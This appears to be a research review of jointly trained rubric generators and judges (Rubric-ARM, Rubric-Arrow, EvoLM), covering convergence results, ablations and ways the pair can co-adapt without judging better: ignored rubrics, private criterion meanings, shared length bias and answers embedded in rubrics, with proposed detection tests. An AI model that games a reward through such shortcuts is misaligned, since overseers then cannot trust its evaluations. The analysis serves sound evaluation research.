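Rubric-ARM's generator sees only the prompt, so it can't produce this posterior. Suppose two preference pairs have the same prompt, but length decided one label and tone decided the other. The posterior would favour a length rubric for one pair and a tone rubric for the other. The generator has to give each rubric the same probability for both pairs, so it learns a prior instead.

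Xu and colleagues describe the generator as an amortised approximation, meaning that one network replaces a separate calculation for every example. The network can approximate each example's posterior only if it receives the information that posterior depends on. The generator's reward also differs from the objective of the estimation step, which would leave rubric B with a probability of 36%, while maximising accuracy pushes that probability towards zero. The method section of the ICML version no longer contains the comparison.

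EvoLM's theory has the same limitation. Li and colleagues derive their generator's objective from variational inference, a family of methods for approximating a posterior, but their generator also sees only the question. In training, they replace the derivation's log-probability reward with a score margin and a format reward, and reduce the weight on the KL penalty from 1 to 0.001. The derivation is a reason to reward rubrics that separate better answers from worse ones, but its bound doesn't apply to the training they ran.

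### When taking turns cannot lower accuracy

A simpler guarantee applies to turn-taking on a shared objective. Let J be the pair's joint accuracy and let a prime mark a model after its update. If each phase accepts a change only when it doesn't lower J, then

J(θᵣ, θⱼ) ≤ J(θᵣ, θⱼ′) ≤ J(θᵣ′, θⱼ′)

J can't exceed 1, so it must level off. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) contains a version of this result for teams of language models. While one model trains, the others are frozen, so it faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fixed rules. Its update is safe if the estimated gain is larger than a penalty that grows with the size of the change. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has a related guarantee for agents that update in sequence, each taking the earlier updates into account.

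The samples must also be up to date. *Order Matters* (2023) shows that an agent's update can lose its guarantee if the agents take turns but all reuse samples collected before the first update. Rubric-ARM avoids this problem because its generator phase collects new verdicts from the judge that has just trained.

Training can level off below the best result. In the table of terse and detailed rubrics, suppose detailed rubrics with a literal judge scored 90% instead of 80%. A pair that had settled on terse rubrics and a loose judge, at 80%, would stay there, because changing either model alone would lower accuracy. A stable pair may also reproduce the labels without judging better.

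Rubric-ARM doesn't meet the conditions for the guarantee. It estimates each update from six or seven outputs per prompt, so an update can lower the true accuracy by chance. Each round also uses a different part of the data, and an update that improves accuracy on one part may reduce it on the rest. Finally, the judge's and generator's rewards share the same goal, except that the judge's also includes a format term.

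### Rubric-Arrow's convergence theorems

Rubric-Arrow moves further from a shared objective because its two phases have different rewards, and only the generator's includes a bonus for brevity. A short rubric that ranks pairs correctly 96% of the time, and gets the bonus whenever it is correct, has an average reward of 1.1 × 0.96 − 0.04 = 1.016. A longer rubric that is always correct but doesn't get the bonus has an average reward of 1. The generator phase can therefore favour a slightly less accurate rubric, and the next judge phase would then start from lower accuracy.

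Jiang and colleagues prove four theorems about this system, the first two of which concern the judge's reward. Theorem 5.1 assumes that repeated scores of an answer vary symmetrically around its average. Under that assumption, the judge's expected reward is above one half exactly when its average score for the preferred answer is higher. Theorem 5.2 gives the benefit of comparing a score with the average of n scores for the other answer. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the preferred answer's average lead is Δ, then

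expected reward = Φ( Δ / (σ√(1 + 1/n)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When Δ equals σ, the expected reward is 0.76 for n = 1 and 0.81 for n = 3, and it can't exceed 0.84 however many scores the judge produces. Averaging therefore gives a steadier signal, though real scores may not follow a normal distribution. A judge that sometimes miscounts with confidence would produce two clusters of scores.

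The other two theorems concern convergence within a phase, while one model trains and the other stays frozen. Theorem 5.3 covers the surrogate objective, the approximation that GRPO optimises at each step. The bound on its average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates, so four times as many updates halve it. Theorem 5.4 covers the true objective, whose gradient may stop shrinking before it reaches zero. The remaining error comes from the limited number of samples, out-of-date samples and clipping.

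A small gradient means only that further small changes would make little difference. The judge may reach such a point for the current rubrics, but the next generator phase changes those rubrics, which changes the judge's objective. The theorems don't connect one phase to the next, so they can't rule out a cycle in which each phase undoes part of what the previous one did. Jiang and colleagues describe alternating until convergence, but their experiment stopped after three rounds.

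### Reversing the order

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of the order by retraining Rubric-ARM with the generator going first in each round. Average accuracy on the ten tests fell from 74.8% to 72.4%, and from 76.2% to 74.9% with five votes.

| Test | Judge first | Generator first | Judge first, five votes | Generator first, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 89.4 | 93.2 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
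| RewardBench Chat Hard | 79.6 | 76.3 | 80.7 | 76.5 |
| PPE-IFEval | 70.8 | 67.3 | 72.0 | 67.8 |
| RewardBench 2 Precise IF | 41.9 | 24.4 | 46.2 | 39.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.8 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| **Average of all ten** | 74.8 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 74.9 |

Precise IF accounts for about 70% of the drop in the single-vote average. Accuracy on the other nine tests falls by an average of 0.8 points, though it rises on four of them, including HelpSteer3, which is probably the closest of the ten to a test of non-verifiable tasks. Removing the format reward caused a similar drop on Precise IF, and voting made up much of the loss in both cases. Single judgements on Precise IF seem to be sensitive to any change in training, so the large drop there isn't strong evidence about the effect of order.

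Xu and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge gives the generator a less noisy signal. Their result fits that explanation, but it could also reflect which model is trained last. Over three rounds, the normal sequence is judge, generator, judge, generator, judge, generator. Reversing every round only moves the last generator phase to the beginning. The reversed run may do worse because it starts with an untrained judge, or because the generator has no chance to adjust to the final judge. Adding a last generator phase to the reversed run would help to separate these explanations.

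### Changing how often the models swap

In EvoLM, the generator and the policy take turns training while the judge stays frozen. Li and colleagues varied the number of steps between swaps.

| Steps before each swap | Policy's average score | Rubric accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.9 | 46.4 |
| 10 | 68.5 | 44.5 |
| 20 | 68.6 | 46.9 |
| 50 | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 68.7 | 48.5 |

They suggest that very short phases end before either role has learned much, while very long ones leave the generator training on the output of an outdated policy. The policy scores are consistent with this, but they span only 1.4 points and could differ by chance. Even with swaps every two steps, which is close to updating both roles together, the policy did better than one trained on GPT-4.1's rubrics (66.7).

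EvoLM's frozen judge may be part of the reason, because in Rubric-ARM the way the judge applies criteria also changes. EvoLM's generator and policy also share one set of weights, so updating one can affect the other. Giving them separate weights left the policy's score at 69.3.

*Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) describes a system that uses the rewards to decide when to switch turns, instead of switching after a set number of steps. Replacing this rule with fixed or random timing lowered both the policy's score and accuracy on RewardBench 2. Random timing did about as well as fixed timing, scoring 71.4 against 71.3 for the policy and 45.3 against 44.3 on RewardBench 2. Switching at a useful moment therefore seems to matter more than switching regularly. Under the full method, 24.5% of output groups gave no training signal because their rewards were all alike, mostly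 all high. This share showed no sustained increase during training.

### A direct test, and longer runs

A direct test of turn-taking would start two generator-judge pairs from the same warm-up models, then train one pair in turns and update both models in the other after every batch. Each model would get the same number of updates under both schedules. Each schedule would need several runs, because a noisier schedule might fail in only some of them.

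We also can't tell from Rubric-ARM's three rounds what would happen in a longer run. EvoLM trained for 1,000 steps, and some changes appeared only gradually. Without a reward for valid formatting, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23% with one version of the reward. The policy still averaged 69.5, so the problem wasn't visible in its score. Rubric-ARM's generator has no format reward either. In an EvoLM run with a different rubric prompt, the average number of criteria rose slowly from 4.9 to 6.9 over the first 700 steps, then jumped to 11.7 by step 900.

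## How could the two adapt to each other without judging better?

Joint training rewards both the rubric generator and the judge when the judge's verdict matches the preference label. Better criteria and more careful checking can produce a match, but so can behaviours that work only for this generator with this judge, or only on data like the training pairs. Learning such behaviours is called co-adaptation. It could happen in at least four ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

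| Mechanism | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored rubrics | The judge reaches its verdict without using the criteria | Partly observed, in judges without joint training |
| Private meanings | The two models give the words in a rubric their own meanings | Argument only |
| Shared bias | The two models settle on a shortcut that the labels happen to reward, such as length | Judges have such biases, but the evidence on whether joint training strengthens them is mixed |
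| Answers inside rubrics | The generator writes the answer it expects into a criterion | Observed in EvoLM, where the judge is frozen |

### Ignored rubrics

In the earlier notation, the generator writes rubric r with probability π(r), and the judge is then right with probability p(r). If the judge ignores the rubric, p(r) is the same number p for every rubric. The gradient of joint accuracy with respect to the generator's parameters is then

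∇ Σ π(r)·p(r) = p · ∇ Σ π(r) = p · ∇1 = 0

because the probabilities of all possible rubrics always add up to 1. No change to the generator can raise its expected reward, however bad its rubrics are. In Rubric-ARM all six sampled rubrics would get the same reward, so the rewards would give GRPO nothing to learn from. In Rubric-Arrow the brevity bonus would remain, and the generator would learn only to write fewer criteria.

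A judge can also ignore rubrics some of the time. If it follows the rubric in a fraction q of cases and otherwise relies on its own opinion, the accuracy gap between any two rubrics shrinks to q times its original size. In the earlier example of a 90% rubric and a 50% rubric, a judge that follows the rubric one time in five reduces the gap from 40 points to 8.

The label reward does not discourage this. The generator writes the rubric from the prompt alone, so a judge that already has the prompt and both answers gets no further information from the rubric about which answer the label favours. The rubric can help only by supplying some of the reasoning the judge would otherwise have to do, and a judge that improves with training may need that help less.

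A few features of the training make this kind of adaptation harder. New data in each round stop the judge from relying on labels it memorised in earlier rounds. Rubric-ARM's format reward makes the judge discuss every criterion, though the judge can write a discussion that fits a verdict it would have reached anyway. Xu and colleagues credit this reward with preventing skipped criteria, but they report only accuracy, which changed little on most tests when they removed the reward. This is consistent with a judge that can reach most labels without checking every criterion. Rubric-Arrow has a stronger safeguard because a program computes the score from its judge's verdicts on each criterion, but the judge could still mark every criterion according to its overall impression of the answer.

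### Do judges follow the rubrics they receive?

Kawabata and Sugawara came closest to testing this directly. They used GRPO to train two 8-billion-parameter judges to pick the labelled answer without any rubrics. They then tested the judges on hard pairs from RM-Bench, in which the worse answer has the more attractive style, and found that most rubrics from the untrained base model hardly changed the judges' confidence.

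This could mean either that the judges ignored the rubrics or that the rubrics weren't useful. To find out which, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 rate each from 1 to 5. They then compared accuracy on 300 pairs that had at least one good and one poor rubric.

| Rubric given to the judge | Tulu3-8B judge | Qwen3-8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
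| Rated 4 or 5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

Rubrics clearly can make the judges' decisions better or worse, but the size of the effect is less certain. GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the chosen answer from the rejected one, so the rubrics rated as good were partly selected for pointing to the right answer.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a different small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, responded much less to a changed criterion. For 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, they kept the answer fixed and had another model reverse the meaning of one criterion. A judge that follows the criterion should then reverse its verdict. Qwen did so in 16.8% of cases when Gemma had written the answer and in 32.2% when Llama had.

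The same team also kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it. The judge's verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Since the judge often missed changes in the answer too, the results are as much evidence of a weak judge as of an ignored rubric. Some of the reversals may also be faulty, because a 7-billion-parameter model wrote them.

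A tendency to accept criteria would explain both results, since a judge that marks nearly everything as satisfied will accept both a criterion and its opposite. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in training rewards, reports that rubric judges err mostly by marking unmet criteria as satisfied. On science rubrics, one weak judge had a false-positive rate of 19.8% and a false-negative rate of 4.4%, measured against a panel of frontier models.

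Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier on the text of the criteria, without any answers, and it predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. This is weaker evidence, because some criteria are harder to satisfy than others and their wording may reveal which.

Stronger judges seem to follow rubrics closely. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes a test with 24 correct and 48 flawed reports. Changing the rubric's requirements moved the share of correct reports that passed from about 4% to about 96%, while changing the judge usually moved it by only a few points. *Checking the Checkers* cites another experiment in which negating the rubrics cut scores from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving out criteria lowered them much less. The large gains from human-written rubrics on RubricBench also depend on judges using the rubrics they are given.

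None of these judges was trained jointly with a generator. Rubric-ARM's judge is always given a rubric during training, which could teach it to rely on rubrics more than Kawabata and Sugawara's judges do. But its reward would be the same if it learned to judge without using them.

### Private meanings

Suppose the generator writes "is concise" whenever it means "cites sources", and "cites sources" whenever it means "is concise". If the judge makes the same swap when it reads the rubric, every verdict stays the same. More generally, let f be any one-to-one recoding of rubrics. The new generator writes f(r) where the old one wrote r, and the new judge decodes it before applying it:

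π′(f(r)) = π(r) and p′(f(r)) = p(r), so Σ π′(f(r))·p′(f(r)) = Σ π(r)·p(r)

The shared reward therefore doesn't determine what the criteria mean. Preference labels can't be used to detect the recoding either, because they apply only to the final verdict. A developer who read the rubrics would misunderstand why an answer won, and a different judge would apply the wrong criteria.

The generator and judge are unlikely to swap the meanings of terms wholesale. The warm-up data are in ordinary English, so both models start with ordinary meanings. If the generator swapped two terms while the judge was frozen, accuracy would fall and GRPO would reverse the change. The penalty for moving away from the reference model also favours ordinary language. It is small: if the generator always writes a word to which the reference model gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the divergence is about 6.9 and the penalty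 only 0.007. But a pure recoding earns no extra reward to offset even that. And a generator that can't see the answers can't use a code to signal which one is better.

Gradual drift in how the judge applies vague words is more plausible. "Clear", "appropriate" and "comprehensive" have no exact meaning, so the judge can change how it applies them without any drop in accuracy. The generator may then use a word more often because of how the judge now applies it.

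How a judge weighs criteria against each other can also drift. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers scored on five yes/no criteria. The instructions allowed a judge to pick a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. When the criteria conflicted, the judge had to defer. In 577 cases, judges picked an unsupported winner in both answer orders. Each time, they chose the answer that met more criteria, applying a rule of their own that the instructions had banned.

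Rubric-ARM leaves room for such rules because its judge weighs the criteria itself. The generator could adapt to the judge's weighting, and nobody could detect this by reading the rubric. Rubric-Arrow removes the judge's freedom to choose the weights by fixing them in the scoring formula.

No study seems to have observed private meanings in a jointly trained generator and judge. EvoLM can't produce a fully shared code because its judge is frozen and can't learn one. Many of EvoLM's rubrics became malformed when training included no format reward, but a malformed rubric can still be in plain English, so this isn't evidence that meanings had changed.

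### Shared bias

A shortcut is harder to prevent than a code because it can raise the reward. In an invented set of 1,000 training pairs, the longer answer is the labelled winner 65% of the time, while careful checking against the rubric recovers the label in 62% of pairs, whichever answer is longer.

| Correct verdicts | Longer answer labelled better (650 pairs) | Shorter answer labelled better (350 pairs) | All 1,000 pairs |
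|---|---|---|---|
| Careful checking | 403 | 217 | 620 |
| Always choosing the longer answer | 650 | 0 | 650 |

In the judge phase, a judge that reads "comprehensive" as "longer" earns more reward than one that checks the content. In the generator phase, rubrics containing "comprehensive" then lead to more correct verdicts than other rubrics, so the generator uses the word more often. Joint accuracy rises in both phases. On test data where the longer answer also wins 65% of the time, the generator and judge would appear to have improved by three points over the 62% that careful checking achieves. If the longer answer won only half the time, their accuracy would be 50%, compared with 62% for careful checking. If the longer answer were always worse, they would get every comparison wrong.

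Combining the two methods wouldn't help in this example. If their errors are independent, length is right about 53% of the time when they disagree, so a judge with only these two signals gets the most reward by following length every time. If the judge could tell how strongly one answer meets the criteria, it could do better by checking them, but length would still influence its verdicts.

Most of the safeguards help little here. The bias is in the labels, so new data with the same kind of labels would contain it too. Many of the labels in OpenRubrics come from models, which have their own biases. The three extra points of accuracy add 0.03 to the average reward, more than four times the 0.007 penalty in the previous example. The generator can't see which answer is longer, but it only needs to write a word that triggers the judge's shortcut. Rubric-Arrow's judge sees one answer at a time,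 so it can't pick the longer of two, but it can still give long answers higher scores.

How much there is to gain from length depends on the data. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) extracts reusable criteria from preference pairs. It gives length and brevity as examples of criteria that separate many pairs but favour the preferred answer only about half the time. It removes such criteria by keeping only those on which the preferred answer scores higher often enough, which raised judge accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. This filter could keep length in the invented example, where length agrees with the labels 65% of the time, because a filter based on preferences can't detect a bias in those preferences.

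The limited evidence on length bias in jointly trained systems is mixed. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments with one round of DPO, policies trained using Rubric-Arrow's jointly trained models scored 8.4 points higher on AlpacaEval than those trained using its warm-up models, but only 3.6 points higher after correcting for length. Iterated DPO gave similar results, so part of the gain may come from longer answers. In online training, the jointly trained models raised the corrected score but slightly lowered the uncorrected one. A preference for confident or professional-sounding language would be harder to notice than a length bias, because length is easy to measure.

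The generator and the judge also start from the same base model, so they may share biases before training begins. Li and colleagues studied a related problem in EvoLM, where one model normally writes both the rubrics and the answers. Using separate models for the two tasks raised rubric accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 46.0% to 48.4%, and they suggest this is because a single model tends to write criteria that its own answers already meet. The gain is small, however, and changing how often training switched between the tasks moved the same score by up to four points.

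Liu and Wang observed that ReVeR's generator shifted from explicit requirements towards generic qualities. That shift would make this problem worse, because generic qualities leave the most room for a judge's own habits.

### Answers inside rubrics

A generator can work out the answer to a prompt and put it in a criterion, as EvoLM's generator did with the maximum area of 144.

Suppose each pair has one correct and one incorrect response. The generator's stated answer is right with probability g. When it is wrong, the incorrect response contains the same error with probability s. If the judge follows the criterion and breaks ties by coin toss,

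accuracy = g + ½ · (1 − g)(1 − s)

With g = 0.8 and s = 0.2, accuracy is 88%, which would be a large improvement for a judge that gets 65% of such pairs right by itself. The verdicts on these questions really would be better, but the improvement comes from the generator's knowledge, and the judge is no better at assessing an answer. With s = 0.8, accuracy falls to 82%, and the errors are concentrated on responses that make the same mistake as the generator. Shared mistakes are more likely when one base model writes both rubrics and responses. Asking the judge to vote five times with the same rubric wouldn't correct them.

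Li and colleagues tracked how EvoLM's criteria changed during training, using the same 100 prompts throughout. They counted a criterion as specific if a text search found a number, a formula or an exact string in it.

| Training step | Criteria per rubric | Characters per criterion | Specific criteria | Bare labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 57 | 6.9% | 21.9% |
| 100 | 3.7 | 59 | 6.9% | 23.5% |
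| 300 | 3.9 | 77 | 8.8% | 9.0% |
| 500 | 4.0 | 84 | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| 700 | 4.0 | 90 | 12.3% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 112 | 19.3% | 0.3% |

The share of specific criteria nearly tripled, but the rubrics also had fewer criteria overall, so the number of specific criteria per rubric rose less, from about 0.35 to 0.58. In a run with a different rubric prompt, the final share was only 7.3%, but the rubrics averaged 11.4 criteria, which works out to about 0.83 specific ones per rubric.

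These counts don't measure how often the generator stated its own answer, because many of the numbers and strings come from the prompt. When a user asked for a three-paragraph summary with the word "innovation" at least twice in each paragraph, the trained rubric repeated those requirements, which is useful and carries little risk. The search also misses answers written in words, such as a rubric on blood clotting that named fibrinogen and thrombin. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the stated answers were right.

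The same tendency can cause problems on prompts with no correct answer. One user described a constant sense of dread and asked for help understanding it. At step 100, the heaviest criterion asked for an accurate explanation of dread, with 40% of the weight. By step 1,000, a criterion asking for coping strategies, such as grounding techniques and professional help, had 60%. Coping strategies are easier for a small judge to check, but the user had asked to understand the feeling. An answer that explained it well without offering any strategies would lose most of the points.

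Rubric-ARM and Rubric-Arrow discourage such criteria by instructing the generator to leave out topic-specific content. The warm-up rubrics follow this rule, but the reinforcement learning reward doesn't enforce it. Rubric-Arrow's birding rubric partly breaks it by naming activity level and record-keeping as distinctions to look for, which gives away part of the answer. That is only one example, and neither team reports how common such criteria are or whether they become more common during training.

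Labels give some protection, since a criterion that contains a wrong answer tends to produce wrong verdicts and lose reward. Hiding the responses from the generator also helps, because it can't copy details from the better one. Kawabata and Sugawara's generators, however, read both responses. Rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B raised the Tulu3 judge's average accuracy from 55.0% to 70.4%, while rubrics from its own model lowered it to 52.8%. Some of that gain may come from better criteria, and some from the larger model's assessment of the two responses reaching the judge through the rubric.

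### Tests that could detect each problem

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues appear to have tested their trained judges with blank, shuffled or swapped rubrics. The tests below would each change one thing and compare the jointly trained models with their warm-up versions.

| Test | Sign of a problem | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rubric or use one from another prompt | Accuracy hardly falls | Ignored rubrics |
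| Reverse the meaning of a criterion | The verdict on it stays the same | Ignored rubrics |
| Shuffle or paraphrase the criteria | Verdicts change often | Private meanings |
| Give the rubrics to a judge from another model family | The gain from joint training disappears | Private meanings |
| Use pairs in which the longer or better-formatted answer is worse | Accuracy falls during joint training | Shared bias |
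| Ask people to check individual criteria | Many stated answers are wrong or irrelevant | Answers inside rubrics |

The comparison with the warm-up matters because a single measurement after training can mislead. In an invented example, joint training raises accuracy from 70% to 75%, while accuracy with a blank rubric rises from 60% to 73%. The rubric added ten points before joint training but adds only two afterwards. Overall accuracy improved because the judge learned to do without the rubric's criteria.

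A blank rubric is also unfamiliar to a judge that has always been given criteria, so its accuracy might fall only because the input is unusual. Using rubrics from other prompts avoids that problem but leaves generic criteria such as accuracy and clarity in place, so the test works best on prompts with strict requirements.

A judge may also keep its accuracy with a swapped rubric because it recognises that the rubric is unsuitable. Kawabata and Sugawara trained C2's judge to do this and gave it mixtures of good and poor rubrics. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, its accuracy with Qwen3-8B fell from 76% to 70%, while that of a judge without this training fell from 73% to 52%. With the weaker Tulu3 model and mostly good rubrics, C2 did slightly worse than the ordinary judge (51% against 53%), which suggests that it rejected some useful rubrics. A swapped-rubric test therefore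 needs to be paired with a test that uses human-written rubrics, which should improve the accuracy of a judge that can tell good rubrics from poor ones but not of a judge that ignores rubrics.

A paraphrase test also needs a baseline, because ordinary judges are sensitive to wording. Roy and colleagues measured how well an off-the-shelf judge's scores under an original rubric correlated with its scores under a paraphrase, using rubrics from six methods. The best method averaged a correlation of 0.70. Private meanings would be a reasonable explanation only if joint training made a judge clearly more sensitive to paraphrasing than its warm-up version.

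A judge from another model family wouldn't have learned the pair's private code, but it may share a bias with the original judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on some criteria every language-model judge it tested differed from human raters in the same direction, possibly because of similar training or an overly literal reading of the criteria. Agreement between families is better evidence against private meanings than against shared bias. Poor transfer between families isn't conclusive evidence of private meanings either, since *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) reports that trained generators transfer unevenly even between evaluation sets.

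RubricBench has pairs suitable for testing for shared bias. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included rejected answers that were much longer, better formatted or more confident in tone than the preferred ones. Rubric-ARM's mixed results on two RubricBench sections, reported earlier, combine these pairs with pairs that are difficult in other ways, so separate scores for each type of surface cue would be more informative.

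Checks of individual criteria usually start from an expert rubric. According to *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026), most studies compare either the criteria or the scores of the generated rubric with those of the expert one. Zhang and colleagues compare the criteria, and define the hallucination rate as the share of generated criteria that match no expert criterion. A high rate doesn't prove that the extra criteria are bad, because an expert can omit something useful. Another method is to insert one error into a good response and see whether the altered copy scores lower under the rubric. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* describes a medical study that did this with clinical errors.

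Roy and colleagues try to defeat each criterion. One model writes a response meant to score well on the criterion while violating its purpose, the judge scores it, and a separate model checks whether the response really violates that purpose. Editing the criteria reduced the share of successful attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed. The rubrics on which judges agreed most weren't the hardest to exploit, so agreement alone is a poor test of whether a criterion works.

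Most of these tests need no further training. Xu and colleagues have released Rubric-ARM's generator and judge, and RubricBench provides pairs with human-written rubrics, so an outside group could run the blank, swapped and human-rubric conditions on the same data. Measuring the effect of joint training would also need the warm-up models, or Rubric-RM as a rough substitute.

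## Do jointly trained rubrics work with a different judge?

The most direct available test for co-adaptation is to keep the rubrics and change the judge. If the generator has developed a private code f, its own judge can decode the recoded rubric f(r), but an outside judge K reads the words literally. If k(r) is the probability that K picks the labelled winner with rubric r, its accuracy is now

Σ π(r)·k(f(r)) instead of Σ π(r)·k(r)

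and nothing in the training keeps these two sums equal.

An outside judge's score with jointly trained rubrics depends partly on the judge's own ability. Isolating the effect of joint training requires comparing the same judge's scores with rubrics from the generator before and after joint training. No published test seems to make this comparison for Rubric-ARM or Rubric-Arrow. The closest substitute for the generator before joint training is Rubric-RM's generator, which has the same base model and was trained only by imitation.

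### GPT-4.1-mini as the outside judge

*Rubrics on Trial* compared the released generators of all three systems using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison. The two papers share a lead author, and both use the trained generators as baselines for methods that refine prompted rubrics.

In both papers, GPT-4.1-mini judged one answer at a time, marking each criterion as met or not met. An answer's score was the share of criteria it met, and a tie counted as half correct. The "prompted" rubrics came from a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the first paper and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite in the second. Each cell below gives the first paper's accuracy, then the second's.

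| Test | Prompted | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM | Rubric-Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, average of four sets | 68.1 / 63.9 | 63.3 / 64.9 | 63.2 / 64.7 | 61.3 / 59.6 |
| RM-Bench Chat | 63.0 / 64.4 | 65.4 / 66.2 | 66.3 / 68.1 | 66.8 / 62.6 |
| RM-Bench Maths | 79.6 / 77.6 | 67.1 / 67.2 | 67.3 / 67.8 | 64.0 / 63.6 |
| RM-Bench Code | 65.4 / 69.0 | 69.2 / 69.0 | 69.1 / 68.9 | 65.9 / 65.8 |
| RM-Bench Safety | 86.1 / 89.9 | 76.7 / 74.8 | 75.9 / 74.1 | 67.9 / 65.8 |
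| RewardBench Chat Hard | 73.3 / 74.7 | 71.6 / 74.9 | 78.0 / 78.3 | 76.0 / 79.1 |
| **Average of all nine sets** | 71.1 / 70.1 | 67.0 / 68.0 | 67.7 / 68.5 | 65.1 / 63.9 |

On average, all three trained generators do worse than prompting. Much of the gap comes from maths and safety, which are very different from the open-ended tasks these systems target. On the two chat sets, Rubric-ARM's rubrics beat the prompted ones by 3.3 to 4.7 points in both papers.

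The comparison between Rubric-ARM and Rubric-RM matters more for co-adaptation. On Chat Hard, Rubric-ARM leads by 6.4 points in the first paper and 3.4 in the second, compared with 5.5 when each system uses its own judge. If Rubric-ARM's generator had learned to write criteria that only its own judge could interpret, it would have lost most of that lead, so this is the best evidence that its criteria keep their ordinary meaning.

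A rubric generator learns nothing from a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the rubrics. So if joint training is what made Rubric-ARM's rubrics more useful to GPT-4.1-mini, differences between rubrics must have affected the verdicts of Rubric-ARM's own judge at least some of the time during training.

Across the other eight sets, Rubric-ARM's average lead over Rubric-RM is under 0.2 points in both papers. On JudgeBench, the lack of a clear lead isn't a sign of co-adaptation, because Rubric-ARM had no lead there with its own judge either, at least on the two sections that Liu and Wang tested. RM-Bench Chat is less clear, because Rubric-ARM led by 3.5 points with its own judge but by only 1.0 and 1.9 with GPT-4.1-mini. Some of the original lead may have depended on using the rubric generator with the judge it was trained with, or it may have come from Rubric-ARM's judge being better trained.

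The two papers also give a rough idea of the noise. With the same generators, judge and scoring rule, Rubric-RM's score on Chat Hard differs by 3.3 points between the papers, and Rubric-Arrow's score on RM-Bench Chat differs by 4.1. A lead of one or two points on a single set is therefore too small to interpret.

### Why prompting did better on average

The prompted generators were much larger than the 8-billion-parameter trained ones, and a large model can often solve the problem and put the solution in the rubric. In one example from *Rubrics on Trial*, the problem is to pick the prime from four numbers, and the rubric contains the criterion "Selects (C) 29". GPT-4.1-mini only has to look for that choice. Rubric-ARM instructs its generator to leave out topic-specific content, so GPT-4.1-mini has to work out the answer itself.

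Results with other prompted generators fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues prompted five models to write rubrics and used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge for all of them. Accuracy on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong, ranged from 61.5% with GPT-4.1's rubrics to 85.4% with GLM-5.1's. On Chat Hard it ranged only from 72.6% to 75.8%, and Rubric-ARM scored higher than all five, at 78.3%.

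The prompting baseline also varies between papers. With the same judge, rubrics prompted from DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 67.3% on JudgeBench in *Rubrics on Trial* and 83.5% in the later paper. The prompt or the model's settings must explain most of that difference, which is far larger than any gap between the trained generators.

Equal weights put the trained generators at a further disadvantage, because their rubrics distinguish hard rules from principles. For example, a rubric might have one hard rule and four principles. Answer A meets the rule and one principle, while answer B breaks the rule but meets three principles. A would win by 4/7 to 3/7 if the rule had a weight of 3 and each principle a weight of 1, but B would win by 3/5 to 2/5 if all the weights were equal.

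Scoring answers separately also puts Rubric-ARM at a disadvantage. Its generator learned to write rubrics for a judge that sees both answers and can use a criterion like "uses vivid language" to decide which is more vivid. A judge that gives yes/no verdicts on one answer at a time may pass both, which can produce a tie. Ties get half credit, which pulls accuracy towards 50%. For example, if 30% of pairs tie and the judge ranks 75% of the rest correctly, the reported score is 67.5%. Rubric-RM has the same disadvantage, so comparing Rubric-ARM with Rubric-RM is fairer than comparing it with prompting.

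Rubric-Arrow was designed to score single answers, but the test removed both its weights and the probability margins it uses to break ties. Its reward for brevity may have made ties even more common, since a rubric with fewer criteria allows fewer different scores.

However, GPT-4.1-mini isn't fully independent of the trained generators. It wrote the OpenRubrics rubrics that the Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM generators learned to imitate, and Rubric-Arrow's warm-up used them too. It may therefore apply rubrics in that style more easily than other judges would. *Rubrics on Trial* tested four other judges, but only with prompted rubrics and its own refined ones. With prompted rubrics, changing the judge from GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 67.3% to 77.7%. The ranking of the trained generators might also change with another judge.

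### Comparing the criteria with experts' criteria

Comparing the rubric texts directly avoids having to choose a judge. Liu and Wang sampled three rubrics from each generator for each of 419 chat prompts and 123 instruction-following prompts from RubricBench. They then used a matching model to identify which generated criteria meant the same as a criterion in the expert rubric.

| | Rubric-RM, chat | Rubric-ARM, chat | Rubric-RM, instructions | Rubric-ARM, instructions |
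|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of expert criteria recovered | 28.9 | 25.3 | 43.8 | 41.0 |
| Share of own criteria that match | 20.3 | 24.2 | 26.4 | 31.9 |
| F1 | 22.8 | 23.6 | 32.2 | 34.9 |

Rubric-ARM recovers slightly fewer expert criteria, but a larger share of the criteria it writes match an expert criterion. Its shorter rubrics could explain both changes. If joint training had replaced ordinary criteria with signals that only its own judge could use, that share should have fallen.

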